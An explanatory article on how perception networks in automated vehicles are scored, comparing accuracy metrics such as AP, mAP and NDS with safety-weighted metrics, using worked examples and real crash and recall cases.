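# Safety metrics for neural network perception, and their use in training and choosing networks

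## What a perception network produces and how its quality is usually scored

Perception is the part of an automated vehicle that works out what is around it. Neural networks now do much of this work, taking in data from cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) and producing a list of objects, the course of the lanes, or a label for every pixel of an image. Engineers usually score such a network by how closely its output agrees with labels that people have drawn on the same recordings. This kind of score, called a prediction-quality metric, ignores what an error could lead to, while a safety metric counts errors according to the harm they could cause. Safety metrics for perception are fairly new. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022) reviewed the literature on object detection in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* and found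 four earlier works with a similar aim. Many safety metrics are modified versions of the older scores and still rely on counts of hits, misses and false alarms.

### From sensor to brakes

Several programs run in sequence between the sensor and the brakes. The perception network finds the objects in one moment's sensor data. A tracker links detections from successive moments to give each object an identity and a speed. A planner uses the tracked objects to choose a path and a speed for the ego vehicle, the vehicle that carries the sensors. A controller then converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking.

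Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, ran a chain like this in CARLA, a driving simulator. At every timestep, their detector processed a 360-degree lidar scan and drew boxes around the other road users. They discarded boxes with a confidence below 0.3. The tracker matched the remaining boxes with those from the previous timestep and estimated each object's speed from the distance and time between its last two box centres. Only objects tracked for four consecutive frames reached the planner, which produced a series of waypoints for the controller to follow. The simulator supplied the lane and the state of the traffic lights. Carmakers may build their systems differently, but this research system shows how detection errors can affect later stages. With a timestep of 0.1 seconds, a box centre that jitters by 20 cm would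 add 2 m/s to the estimated speed of a parked car. An object that flickers in and out of detection may never reach the planner.

A 2D box on a camera image has four parameters, two for position and two for size. A 3D box has seven: three for the centre, three for length, width and height, and one for the heading. Each box also has a class, such as car or pedestrian, and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Some detectors add a velocity and attributes, such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing.

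Segmentation networks label pixels instead of drawing boxes. A semantic segmentation network assigns a class (road, car, person, sky) to each pixel but does not separate objects of the same class, so two people who overlap in the image form a single patch of "person". An instance segmentation network outputs a separate mask for each object, with a confidence for each mask.

### Deciding whether a detection counts

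To score a detector, an evaluator compares its boxes with the ground truth, the labels taken as correct. A detection that matches a labelled object is a true positive (TP), and one that matches nothing is a false positive (FP). A labelled object without a matching detection is a false negative (FN). If two detections match the same object, the second normally counts as a false positive. Evaluators don't count true negatives, the places where a detector rightly draws no box, because, as Ceccarelli and Montecchi point out, any image has infinitely many of them.

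All of this depends on what "matches" means. The commonest rule uses overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that a detected box $D$ and a ground-truth box $G$ share by the area that they cover together, or the volume in 3D:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|D \cap G|}{|D \cup G|}$$

The overlap score runs from 0 for boxes that do not touch to 1 for a perfect fit. KITTI, a driving benchmark from 2012, requires an overlap of 70% for cars and 50% for pedestrians and cyclists, according to cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*.

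Suppose a car seen from above is 4.5 m long and 2 m wide, and the network predicts a box of exactly the right size but 0.9 m too far ahead. The two boxes share 7.2 m² and together cover 10.8 m², so the IoU is 0.67. Under a 70% rule, this counts as both a missed car and a false detection, because the predicted box matches nothing. The same 0.9 m error for a pedestrian whose box is half a metre deep gives an IoU of zero.

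In *nuScenes* (2019), which introduced a dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues replaced overlap with the distance between box centres on the ground. They did this to separate finding an object from estimating its size and heading, and to give small objects and camera-only detectors a usable score. They apply four distance limits, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m, and average the results. Both boxes in the example above would pass at the three wider limits and fail at the narrowest. The choice of rule can change which detector ranks highest. With KITTI's overlap thresholds, the detectors they compared scored zero on pedestrians and bicycles, so they could not be ranked on those classes. With a 2 m limit on centre distance, a detector that used only camera images beat both lidar detectors on bicycles.

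### Precision, recall and average precision

Once the counts exist, two ratios follow:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

Precision is the share of detections that are real objects, and recall is the share of real objects that the network detected. Both depend on the confidence threshold, the score above which a detection goes on to the planner. Lowering the threshold lets more detections through, which can raise recall but never lower it, and usually lowers precision.

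Suppose a recording contains five real objects and a detector puts out six boxes. Sort the boxes by confidence and lower the threshold past them one at a time:

| Confidence of the box | Real object? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| 0.80 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
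| 0.40 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| 0.25 | yes | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

Plotted against each other, the last two columns give the precision-recall curve. Average precision (AP) is the area under it. In the form that Ceccarelli and Montecchi use, each gain in recall counts with the precision at that point:

$$AP = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

Here AP is 0.2 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.67, or about 0.68. The network doesn't detect the fifth object at any threshold, so the last fifth of the recall axis adds nothing. AP covers all thresholds, but a vehicle uses only one while driving. At a threshold of 0.3, the planner in this example would receive three real objects and two false detections, and would miss the other two real objects.

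Benchmarks differ in how they compute the area under the precision-recall curve. Many first smooth the curve, replacing the precision at each recall level with the best precision at that level or any higher one. KITTI samples the smoothed curve at 40 recall positions, up from 11 before October 2019. nuScenes leaves out the parts where precision or recall is below 10%, because the curve is noisy there. AP scores from different benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable.

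Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over the object classes. For nuScenes it is also a mean over the four distance limits. With $K$ classes, and $AP_k(d)$ for the average precision of class $k$ at a limit of $d$ metres, that gives:

$$mAP = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{AP_k(0.5) + AP_k(1) + AP_k(2) + AP_k(4)}{4}$$

mAP does not penalize a matched box for having the wrong heading or speed. Two of the large benchmarks address this. In *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, which presented the Waymo Open Dataset, Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019) added a variant called APH that weights each true positive by the accuracy of its heading. On the easier of two difficulty levels, their baseline lidar detector scored 63.3 in AP and 62.8 in APH for vehicles. For pedestrians it scored 62.1 in AP but only 50.2 in APH, so it often detected a person but got the direction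 they faced wrong.

The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) goes further. For every matched box, Caesar and colleagues measure the error in position (metres), size (1 minus the IoU after lining the boxes up), heading (radians), velocity (m/s) and attributes (1 minus the accuracy). They average each error over the classes to get five numbers, each written mTP, and combine them with mAP:

$$NDS = \frac{1}{10}\left[5\,mAP + \sum_{mTP}\bigl(1 - \min(1, mTP)\bigr)\right]$$

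Half of the nuScenes detection score (NDS) is mAP, and the five errors share the other half. In the nuScenes paper, PointPillars, which uses lidar, and MonoDIS, which uses camera images, had almost the same mAP (30.5% and 30.4%), but their NDS was 45.3% and 38.4%. Calculating the score from the published errors shows that velocity accounts for nearly the whole gap. PointPillars had an average velocity error of 0.32 m/s and scored 0.68 out of 1 for that term, while MonoDIS had an error of 1.55 m/s and scored 0. MonoDIS also did worse on position, but it did better on attributes by about as much. Because the velocity error is capped at 1, an average error of 10 m/s would have lowered MonoDIS's NDS no more than 1.55 m/s did.

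For segmentation the standard score is IoU again, this time with pixels. For each class, *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) gives it as

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

where the counts are pixels summed over the whole test set. The mean over the classes is the headline figure, mean pixel IoU. Large objects dominate it, since they have more pixels, so the Cityscapes benchmark adds a second version in which each pixel of a small object weighs more and each pixel of a large one less. The same paper tested the two by coarsening the human labels and scoring the result as if a network had produced it. At an eighth of the resolution the ordinary IoU was still 90.7%, and the size-corrected one was 82.8%. At a sixty-fourth they were 63.8% and 35.1%. Distant pedestrians are among the first things to vanish when the resolution drops.

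### What the scores are good for

The strength of these scores is that anyone can recompute them on the same data and get the same number. Three public datasets recur in the literature:

| Dataset | Size | Matching rule | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (2D benchmark) | 7,481 training and 7,518 test images, 80,256 labelled objects | IoU of 0.7 for cars, 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists | AP |
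| nuScenes | 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds, 1.4 million 3D boxes | Centre distance of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m | mAP, NDS |
| Waymo Open Dataset | 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds, about 12 million 3D boxes | IoU of 0.7 for vehicles, 0.5 for pedestrians | AP, APH |

These scores allow very fine comparisons. On KITTI's leaderboard for cars in camera images, the first entry scores 98.06% and the hundredth 94.77%. The scores also help measure how much accuracy an engineering shortcut loses. *Bandwidth-adaptive Cloud-Assisted 360-Degree 3D Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), for example, uses NDS to show how much accuracy a detector loses when its data is compressed. The original nuScenes protocol is still in use. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) follows it on the dataset's validation set, which has 150 scenes and roughly 122,000 labelled objects in range.

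Developers need such comparisons because one project yields many networks. A network's architecture is the layout of its layers and connections. The loss function measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, to make the loss smaller. Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on new data. For example, Sun and colleagues took a detector pre-trained on COCO, a general image collection, and fine-tuned it on Waymo's camera images. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. A candidate network is one combination of architecture, training recipe and checkpoint that developers could select. Schreier and colleagues trained eight architectures and kept two checkpoints of each, after 36 and 72 hours, which gave them 16 candidates.

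An open-loop test scores a candidate network on recorded data, where its output changes nothing that follows. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle acts on the network's output and the scene changes in response. Open-loop scoring took about four minutes per candidate, while driving each one through the simulated routes of the closed-loop test took three days on one graphics card. For all 16 candidates, that is roughly an hour of computing for the open-loop test and 48 days for the closed-loop test. This difference explains much of the appeal of mAP and NDS, even though a higher score does not guarantee a safer vehicle.

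### Missed objects and phantom objects

Accuracy scores are sometimes treated as safety metrics. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists NDS and states that it "directly supports 'Safety'" by quantifying how well a system detects objects. Good detection surely helps safety, but NDS contains no term for harm, and its mAP half combines two kinds of error that cause different harm.

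Ceccarelli and Montecchi use definitions from earlier work to distinguish safety from reliability. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences. Reliability is the continuity of correct service, which for a car means that it keeps driving when it has no reason to stop. A missed object mainly threatens safety, because the planner cannot brake for a cyclist that was not detected. A phantom object mainly threatens reliability, because the vehicle slows or stops for something that does not exist. They therefore associate safety with recall and reliability with precision. The two goals conflict. A detector can reach very high recall by reporting an object almost everywhere, and a car using it would hit very little, but it would stop so often that it would hardly move.

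The confidence threshold sets the trade-off between phantoms and missed objects. In the six-box example, a threshold of 0.85 removes both phantoms but leaves three real objects undetected, while a threshold of 0.2 leaves only one undetected but keeps both phantoms.

This division has exceptions. A phantom on a motorway could make the ego vehicle brake hard in front of a driver who is following too closely, which might cause a rear-end collision. Conversely, missing a parked car in a side street that the ego vehicle is leaving behind harms nobody. Filters against phantoms also introduce a safety risk. The four-frame rule of Schreier and colleagues suppresses a phantom that lasts for a single frame, but it also withholds the detection of a real pedestrian for the first three frames after the detector finds them.

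## Why a higher accuracy score does not mean a safer network

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving down a street at 30 km/h with ten objects around it. Nine are parked cars along the kerb, and the tenth is a pedestrian 12 m ahead, in the vehicle's path. Detector A finds everything except the farthest parked car. Detector B finds all nine cars but misses the pedestrian. Neither reports an object that isn't there, so both have a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 1.

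With detector A, the vehicle, moving at 8.3 m/s, travels about 4 m during half a second of processing and another 5 m while braking at 7 m/s², so it stops nearly 3 m short of the pedestrian. With detector B, nothing triggers braking, and the vehicle reaches the pedestrian 1.4 seconds later at full speed.

### Every object counts the same

The detectors tie because recall counts objects, and a parked car counts as much as the pedestrian. Ceccarelli and Montecchi make the same point with two moving vehicles, one on a collision course with the ego vehicle and one driving away from it at a higher speed. Average precision gives them equal weight, although failing to detect the departing vehicle would have no consequences.

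Averaging over classes, as mAP does, mostly solves the problem in this scene, but only because the pedestrian is the sole member of her class. Detector B has a recall of 1 for cars and 0 for pedestrians, a mean of 0.5, while detector A's mean is 0.94. If a broken-down car stood in the same spot instead, all ten objects would be cars and the detectors would tie again. In a real dataset, the pedestrian class also includes everyone standing safely on the pavement, so missing one pedestrian in danger would lower the class's recall much less.

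### Which way a box is wrong

If a predicted box has the right size but is 0.9 m too far away, its IoU and centre distance are the same as if it were 0.9 m too near. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a truck ahead of the ego vehicle and two predicted boxes with the same overlap and position error. The box that is too far away leaves the near end of the truck uncovered, and a planner may treat that strip as free road.

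The nuScenes rules allow much larger errors. A box centred 3 m beyond a stationary car still counts as a true positive at the 4 m limit, but a planner that aims to stop 2 m behind the car would run into it. If the box were 3 m too close instead, the vehicle would stop 5 m behind the car, which is at worst a nuisance. Both boxes pass at the 4 m limit and fail at the three narrower ones, so they get the same score.

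Boxes that are too near can also cause trouble, because the tracker calculates speed from successive positions. If a box is 2 m too near in one frame and exactly right half a second later, a parked car appears to be pulling away at 4 m/s. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* that a wrong estimate of motion could lead to a collision even if every box is too near.

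### One threshold, many frames

Average precision (AP) depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Suppose a scene has four real objects and the planner accepts only detections with confidence above 0.5. One detector finds all four objects, with confidences of 0.9, 0.45, 0.4 and 0.35, and reports no phantoms. Its AP is 1.0, but the planner receives only one object. Another detector finds three objects, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, misses the fourth, and reports a phantom at 0.6. Its AP is only 0.75, but the planner receives three of the four objects.

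Engineers can partly fix this by choosing a threshold for each detector. At a threshold of 0.3, the first detector in this example would deliver everything. But changing the threshold doesn't help when two detectors' precision-recall curves cross. One detector can have a higher AP because it does better in a region of the curve that no carmaker would use, such as where half of the detections are false, and still be worse than the other at every threshold a vehicle could use.

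Detection benchmarks also score each frame separately. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* describes nuScenes as having two labelled frames per second, so a pedestrian who stays in view for ten seconds appears in about 20 labelled frames. If a detector misses her in four of them, its recall is 0.8 whether the misses are scattered or consecutive. Scattered misses may do no harm, because a tracker can carry her through each gap, but four consecutive misses can remove her from the planner's input for about two seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 m. Such runs are quite plausible, because a shadow or an unusual pose that causes a miss in one frame is usually still there in the next.

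The nuScenes protocol excludes from its score any labelled object that returned no lidar or radar signal. This includes people who are completely hidden for a moment, though a vehicle may still need to remember them. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a recall that followed a collision in which a robotaxi obeyed an officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked the officer from view.

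### Rare scenes and unfamiliar places

Suppose that 60 of the roughly 122,000 objects in the nuScenes validation set are people stepping into the vehicle's path. A detector that missed all 60 would lose only 0.05 percentage points of overall recall. Averaging over classes would help if these people had their own class, but no benchmark has a class for "person stepping off the kerb". Some kinds of object don't count at all, because the nuScenes detection task covers 10 of the 23 classes labelled in the dataset, as Caesar and colleagues explain.

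Dangerous cases can also depend on an unusual combination of ordinary things. In May 2024, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide. The pole stood within the road boundaries with no hard road edge on the map, the perception system had given it a low "damage score", it lay in the car's intended path, and nothing else nearby would have made the car steer clear. If Waymo's account is right, the perception system had registered the pole, so a metric that only matches boxes could have counted it as a correct detection.

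Even a perfect score applies only to the kind of data in the test set. The nuScenes data comes from Boston and Singapore, and a high score on it is weak evidence about driving through smoke, which led Zoox to issue a software recall for its robotaxis (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*). The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has examined crashes of Tesla cars using Full Self-Driving software in glare and in airborne obscurants such as dust. When it reviewed Tesla's responses, it found more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, shows that the agency had upgraded the case to an engineering analysis and was still gathering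 information, so these concerns are not final findings.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had developed the driving system and operated the vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV with a human operator on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her. It also found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from the system's limitations, including its inability to classify the pedestrian correctly and predict her path.

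The system did detect her, 5.6 seconds before impact, and it tracked her until the crash. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The recorded data show what it did instead:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
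| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history, so it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane. It could have predicted that the pedestrian would cross the road outside a crosswalk only if it had continually classified her as a pedestrian.

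The SUV was travelling at about 20 m/s. Uber had limited automated braking to 7 m/s² and its build-up to 5 m/s² each second. Under those limits, the SUV needed about 42 m to stop, so it had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the system still predicted that the pedestrian would stay in the next lane.

This crash mainly illustrates the problem with scoring frames one at a time. The system had registered something at the pedestrian's position throughout the last 5.6 seconds, and much of the harm came from changes in its output from one moment to the next. A standard detection score would have penalized the wrong labels, since a pedestrian labelled as a bicycle counts as a missed pedestrian. But a detector that labelled her a bicycle in every frame would also have received no credit for finding her, even though the constant label would have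 preserved her tracking history. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep the history when a label changes, which by itself would not affect a detector's mAP.

False alarms also played a part. Uber worried that the system would brake hard for hazards that did not exist, so the software delayed emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard. In the Tempe crash, the delay lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. A detector with fewer false alarms might have made such a delay unnecessary.

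### The case for accuracy as a proxy

Developers may still have good reason to rely on mAP, because a network that detects more of everything will usually detect more of what is dangerous. Nearby objects are easier to detect than distant ones because they fill more pixels and return more lidar points, so a generally good detector should do well on many of the objects that matter most. In simulated driving with 16 detectors, Schreier and colleagues found that ordinary AP and NDS both correlated closely with the number of collisions. They also pointed out in 2023 that no earlier proposal for a driving-specific metric had included evidence that the metric was more closely linked to driving performance than mAP was.

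Accuracy scores also have less random error, because they cover more objects. If each object counts as an independent trial, the random error on a recall of 90% is less than 0.1 percentage points for 122,000 objects, but about 4 points for the 60 people stepping into the road. A safety metric that concentrates on those 60 could easily rank two networks in the wrong order by chance. Safety metrics also depend on their designers' judgement about what is dangerous, and a poor definition can reward useless behaviour. Under the safety requirement that Liao and colleagues proposed in 2022, a detector could pass by placing every box directly in front of the vehicle, which would then never move. For this reason, they intended their metric to complement accuracy scores.

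The argument that accuracy can stand in for safety is weaker when networks have similar scores. Schreier and colleagues included half-trained checkpoints to get a wider spread of behaviour, and almost any sensible score can separate a poor detector from a good one. Developers choosing a network for a vehicle are more likely to compare candidates a point or two apart, and one detector's small lead could come entirely from being better at detecting distant parked cars.

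Ceccarelli and Montecchi found that weighting objects by danger changed the ranking of nine detectors in several settings. Liao and colleagues found in 2026 that some detectors with strong mAP and NDS did less well on a safety-oriented score. Both teams, however, designed their own safety scores. A change in ranking shows that two scores disagree, but collision data are needed to tell which is the better guide to safety.

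A fair test of a safety metric would compare networks with nearly the same mAP. Researchers would fix the metric in advance, calculate it for each network on recorded data, and then drive every network in closed-loop tests with several planners and many rare and dangerous scenes. If the metric could predict which networks crash more often, developers would have a good reason to use it when choosing between networks with similar mAP. If it could not, accuracy would be an adequate proxy for safety and the metric would add little.

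Such a test would need a lot of driving. Suppose one network causes 10% fewer collisions than another. If collisions occur independently, testers would need to record about 760 from the worse network before the difference was twice as large as the random variation. Running both networks through identical scenes should reduce that number. Crash records from public roads would be more realistic, but they are often incomplete. In the Tesla investigation, NHTSA wrote that limitations in the company's data and labelling could have caused relevant crashes to be under-reported.

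## Weighting each object by the danger of missing it

The two detectors in the street scene tied because recall gave a parked car the same weight as the pedestrian. The obvious remedy is to weight each object by the danger of missing it and score each detector by the share of the total weight it finds. If the pedestrian weighs 1 and each of the nine cars weighs 0.05, the total is 1.45. Detector A misses the farthest car, so its weighted recall is 1.40/1.45, or 0.97. Detector B misses the pedestrian, which lowers its weighted recall to 0.45/1.45, or 0.31.

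A person can choose such weights by hand for one scene, but a metric has to calculate them for thousands of frames. The published methods calculate them from criticality and severity. Criticality is how much detecting a given object now matters for avoiding a collision. Severity is how bad the injury would be if the collision happened.

### Criticality from the closest approach

Ceccarelli and Montecchi calculate criticality from positions and velocities alone. They assume that the ego vehicle and the object both keep their current velocity, and they subtract one velocity from the other. In the resulting picture the ego vehicle stands still and the object moves past it in a straight line. If $p$ is the object's position relative to the ego vehicle and $v$ is its relative velocity, the object reaches its closest point after a time $\Delta t$, at a distance $r$:

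$$\Delta t = -\frac{p \cdot v}{|v|^2} \qquad r = |p + v\,\Delta t|$$

The present distance $d$, the passing distance $r$ and the time $\Delta t$ each become a weight between 0 and 1. Each weight starts at 1, falls along a parabola, and reaches 0 at a limit that the evaluator sets:

$$\kappa_d = \max\left(0,\, 1 - \frac{d^2}{D_{max}^2}\right) \quad \kappa_r = \max\left(0,\, 1 - \frac{r^2}{R_{max}^2}\right) \quad \kappa_t = \max\left(0,\, 1 - \frac{\Delta t^2}{T_{max}^2}\right)$$

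The object's criticality combines them:

$$\kappa = 1 - (1-\kappa_d)(1-\kappa_r)(1-\kappa_t)$$

The criticality is 1 if any one of the weights is 1. Ceccarelli and Montecchi wanted this so that an object is critical if it is very close, will pass very close, or will arrive very soon.

Suppose an ego vehicle is driving at 10 m/s, and a pedestrian 20 m ahead and 3 m to the right is walking left at 1.5 m/s. They reach the same place after 2 seconds, so the passing distance $r$ is 0. Ceccarelli and Montecchi use limits of 30 m, 20 m and 8 s in one of their illustrations. With those limits, the weights are 0.55 for distance, 1 for passing distance and 0.94 for time, and the criticality is 1.

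The model rates a parked car at the kerb almost as critical as a pedestrian about to be run over. If the car stands where the pedestrian was, the ego vehicle will pass it at 3 m. With a limit of 20 m, that distance still gives a weight of 0.98, and the criticality comes to 0.999. Tighter limits help only a little. Even with an $R_{max}$ of 5 m, the smallest that Ceccarelli and Montecchi tried, a parked car ahead and 3 m to the side weighs at least 0.64. If all nine cars in the street scene were parked there, the weighted recall would be at most 0.91 for detector A and at least 0.85 for detector B, a much smaller gap than the hand-picked weights produced.

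A small change in relative speed can also make the criticality jump. If the object is moving away or has the same velocity as the ego vehicle, $\kappa_r$ and $\kappa_t$ are 0 and only distance counts. A car 25 m ahead on a motorway at the same speed as the ego vehicle therefore has a criticality of 0.31 under the same limits. If the ego vehicle is 0.1 m/s faster, the passing distance becomes 0 and the criticality becomes 1, although closing the gap would take more than four minutes. Speed estimates are rarely accurate to 0.1 m/s, so a car's criticality in steady traffic could switch between the two values from frame to frame.

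### From weights to Critical Average Precision

With a weight for every object, Ceccarelli and Montecchi rebuild recall and precision. Below, $\kappa$ is the criticality calculated from the ground truth, and $\kappa'$ is the criticality calculated from the detector's own output:

$$R_S = \frac{\sum_{TP}\kappa'}{\sum_{TP}\kappa + \sum_{FN}\kappa} \qquad P_R = \frac{\sum_{TP}\kappa}{\sum_{TP}\kappa' + \sum_{FP}\kappa'}$$

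$R_S$ is safety-weighted recall, the share of the scene's total criticality that belongs to objects the detector found. $P_R$ is reliability-weighted precision, which falls most when the detector reports a nonexistent object close by or on a collision course, where it could make the vehicle brake unnecessarily. Both have a maximum of 1.

Because the numerator of $R_S$ uses the detector's own estimates of criticality, overestimates can offset missed objects. Suppose a scene has five objects, each with a true criticality of 0.5. A detector finds four of them but gets their positions and speeds slightly wrong, so that each appears to have a criticality of 0.625. The numerator and denominator are then both 2.5, and the safety-weighted recall is 1 despite the miss. However, the overestimation lowers the detector's precision to 0.8.

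Critical Average Precision ($AP_{crit}$) is the area under the curve of $P_R$ against $R_S$ as the confidence threshold moves through its range. Each choice of $D_{max}$, $R_{max}$ and $T_{max}$ gives a separate $AP_{crit}$.

### Nine detectors under 1,500 settings

Ceccarelli and Montecchi ran nine detectors on the nuScenes validation set, scoring only cars within 50 m. Two of the detectors, FCOS and PGD, use camera images, and the other seven are variants of PointPillars that use lidar. They tested 1,500 combinations of the distance limits, which ranged from 5 to 50 m, and the time limit, which ranged from 2 to 30 s.

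When a detection had to lie within 0.5 m of the true centre, $AP_{crit}$ ranked the detectors differently from ordinary AP in 567 of the 1,500 settings (38%), with either two or four detectors changing places each time. When the limit was 4 m, the two rankings differed in 1,425 settings (95%), and in some of these FCOS moved above PGD.

The paper gives scores for one setting per matching rule, chosen from among those that changed the ranking most. Each cell below shows AP and then $AP_{crit}$, with the rank in brackets. Each column heading gives the matching distance, followed by $D_{max}$, $R_{max}$ and $T_{max}$.

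| Detector | 0.5 m (20, 20, 8) | 1 m (20, 25, 10) | 2 m (10, 35, 8) | 4 m (20, 25, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REG1.6 | 0.722 (1), 0.7895 (2) | 0.837 (1), 0.8769 (2) | 0.874 (1), 0.8837 (4) | 0.889 (1), 0.9264 (3) |
| SSNREG | 0.717 (2), 0.7903 (1) | 0.835 (2), 0.8806 (1) | 0.872 (2), 0.8912 (1) | 0.886 (2), 0.9293 (1) |
| REGSEC | 0.713 (3), 0.7773 (3) | 0.825 (4), 0.8728 (3) | 0.863 (4), 0.8838 (3) | 0.875 (5), 0.9205 (4) |
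| SSN | 0.696 (4), 0.7717 (4) | 0.818 (5), 0.8628 (6) | 0.860 (5), 0.8691 (6) | 0.876 (4), 0.9200 (6) |
| REG400 | 0.690 (5), 0.7616 (6) | 0.827 (3), 0.8703 (4) | 0.870 (3), 0.8839 (2) | 0.884 (3), 0.9267 (2) |
| FPN | 0.682 (6), 0.7618 (5) | 0.814 (6), 0.8631 (5) | 0.857 (6), 0.8748 (5) | 0.872 (6), 0.9202 (5) |
| SEC | 0.677 (7), 0.7534 (7) | 0.796 (7), 0.8486 (7) | 0.833 (7), 0.8611 (7) | 0.852 (7), 0.9057 (7) |
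| PGD | 0.172 (8), 0.2711 (8) | 0.450 (8), 0.5658 (8) | 0.703 (8), 0.7382 (8) | 0.828 (8), 0.8860 (8) |
| FCOS | 0.118 (9), 0.1995 (9) | 0.372 (9), 0.4857 (9) | 0.655 (9), 0.7061 (9) | 0.804 (9), 0.8695 (9) |

REG1.6 has the highest AP in every column, but SSNREG ranks first in every column when objects are weighted by criticality. REG1.6 leads by only 0.002 to 0.005 in AP and trails by only 0.0008 to 0.0075 in $AP_{crit}$. It falls to fourth place in the 2 m column, where 0.0002 separates second place from fourth. Differences this small could easily be chance. The gap between the lidar and camera detectors, which is large under the stricter matching rules, remains under $AP_{crit}$.

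$AP_{crit}$ is usually higher than AP because distant cars, which are hard to detect, count for less. For REG1.6 and PGD, it was highest at limits of 25 m, 5 m and 2 s. The weights also make it look more realistic to require high recall. With SSNREG and the 1 m rule, some settings gave a safety-weighted recall of at least 0.9 and a reliability-weighted precision above 0.8, whereas ordinary precision fell sharply as ordinary recall rose.

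Ceccarelli and Montecchi advise developers to set the three limits according to the needs of the application before comparing detectors. This is good advice, because a developer who searched 1,500 settings after the comparison could probably find one that favours the network they already prefer.

### Adding severity and detection time

Ceccarelli and Montecchi's weights don't depend on the type of object, so a missed lorry and a missed child with the same position and velocity get the same criticality. In their 2020 paper *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues at the University of Tübingen had already tried to include the consequences of a crash. They start from two ordinary quality scores. The first is 1 minus the ratio of errors (misses and false alarms) to real objects. The second is the average IoU of the matched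 boxes, which they reduce further when a box fits a nearby object badly. The detection score is the mean of the two, and two safety factors can then lower it.

The first factor depends on collision relevance. Volk and colleagues predict the positions of the ego vehicle and every labelled object over a period 1.1 times the ego vehicle's braking time. At 50 km/h with braking of 7 m/s², this period is about 2.2 seconds. At each step they compare the gap between the ego vehicle and the object with the safe distance defined by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving from 2017. If the detector has missed an object that comes closer than the safe distance, the miss is safety-critical. The calculation ignores red lights because a driver might run one.

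For each safety-critical miss, the researchers estimate the impact speed and look up a factor: 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, 0.5 for a risk of serious ones and 0 for a probable death. The speed thresholds differ between vehicles and vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. The researchers then multiply the score of the whole frame by its lowest factor. They tested this on a KITTI scene after raising the speeds in it to create a collision course. A detector found five of the nine objects and made no false detections, for a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.56. The safety score was 0 because one of the four missed objects was a cyclist on a collision course.

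The other factor depends on the delay between an object entering the critical zone and the network detecting it. Delays longer than the average count double. The factor is 1 for a weighted delay of up to 0.1 s and falls to 0 when the delay reaches the braking time, since by then the vehicle can no longer stop.

Volk and colleagues tested three image detectors on KITTI recordings and three simulated scenarios. Each cell gives mAP and then the safety score:

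| Network | KITTI | Motorway | Crossing | Rural road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.51, 0.48 | 0.21, 0.14 | 0.35, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.78 |
| Faster-RCNN | 0.64, 0.46 | 0.09, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.14 | 0.30, 0.52 |
| RRC | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.04, 0.19 | 0.09, 0.16 | 0.14, 0.79 |

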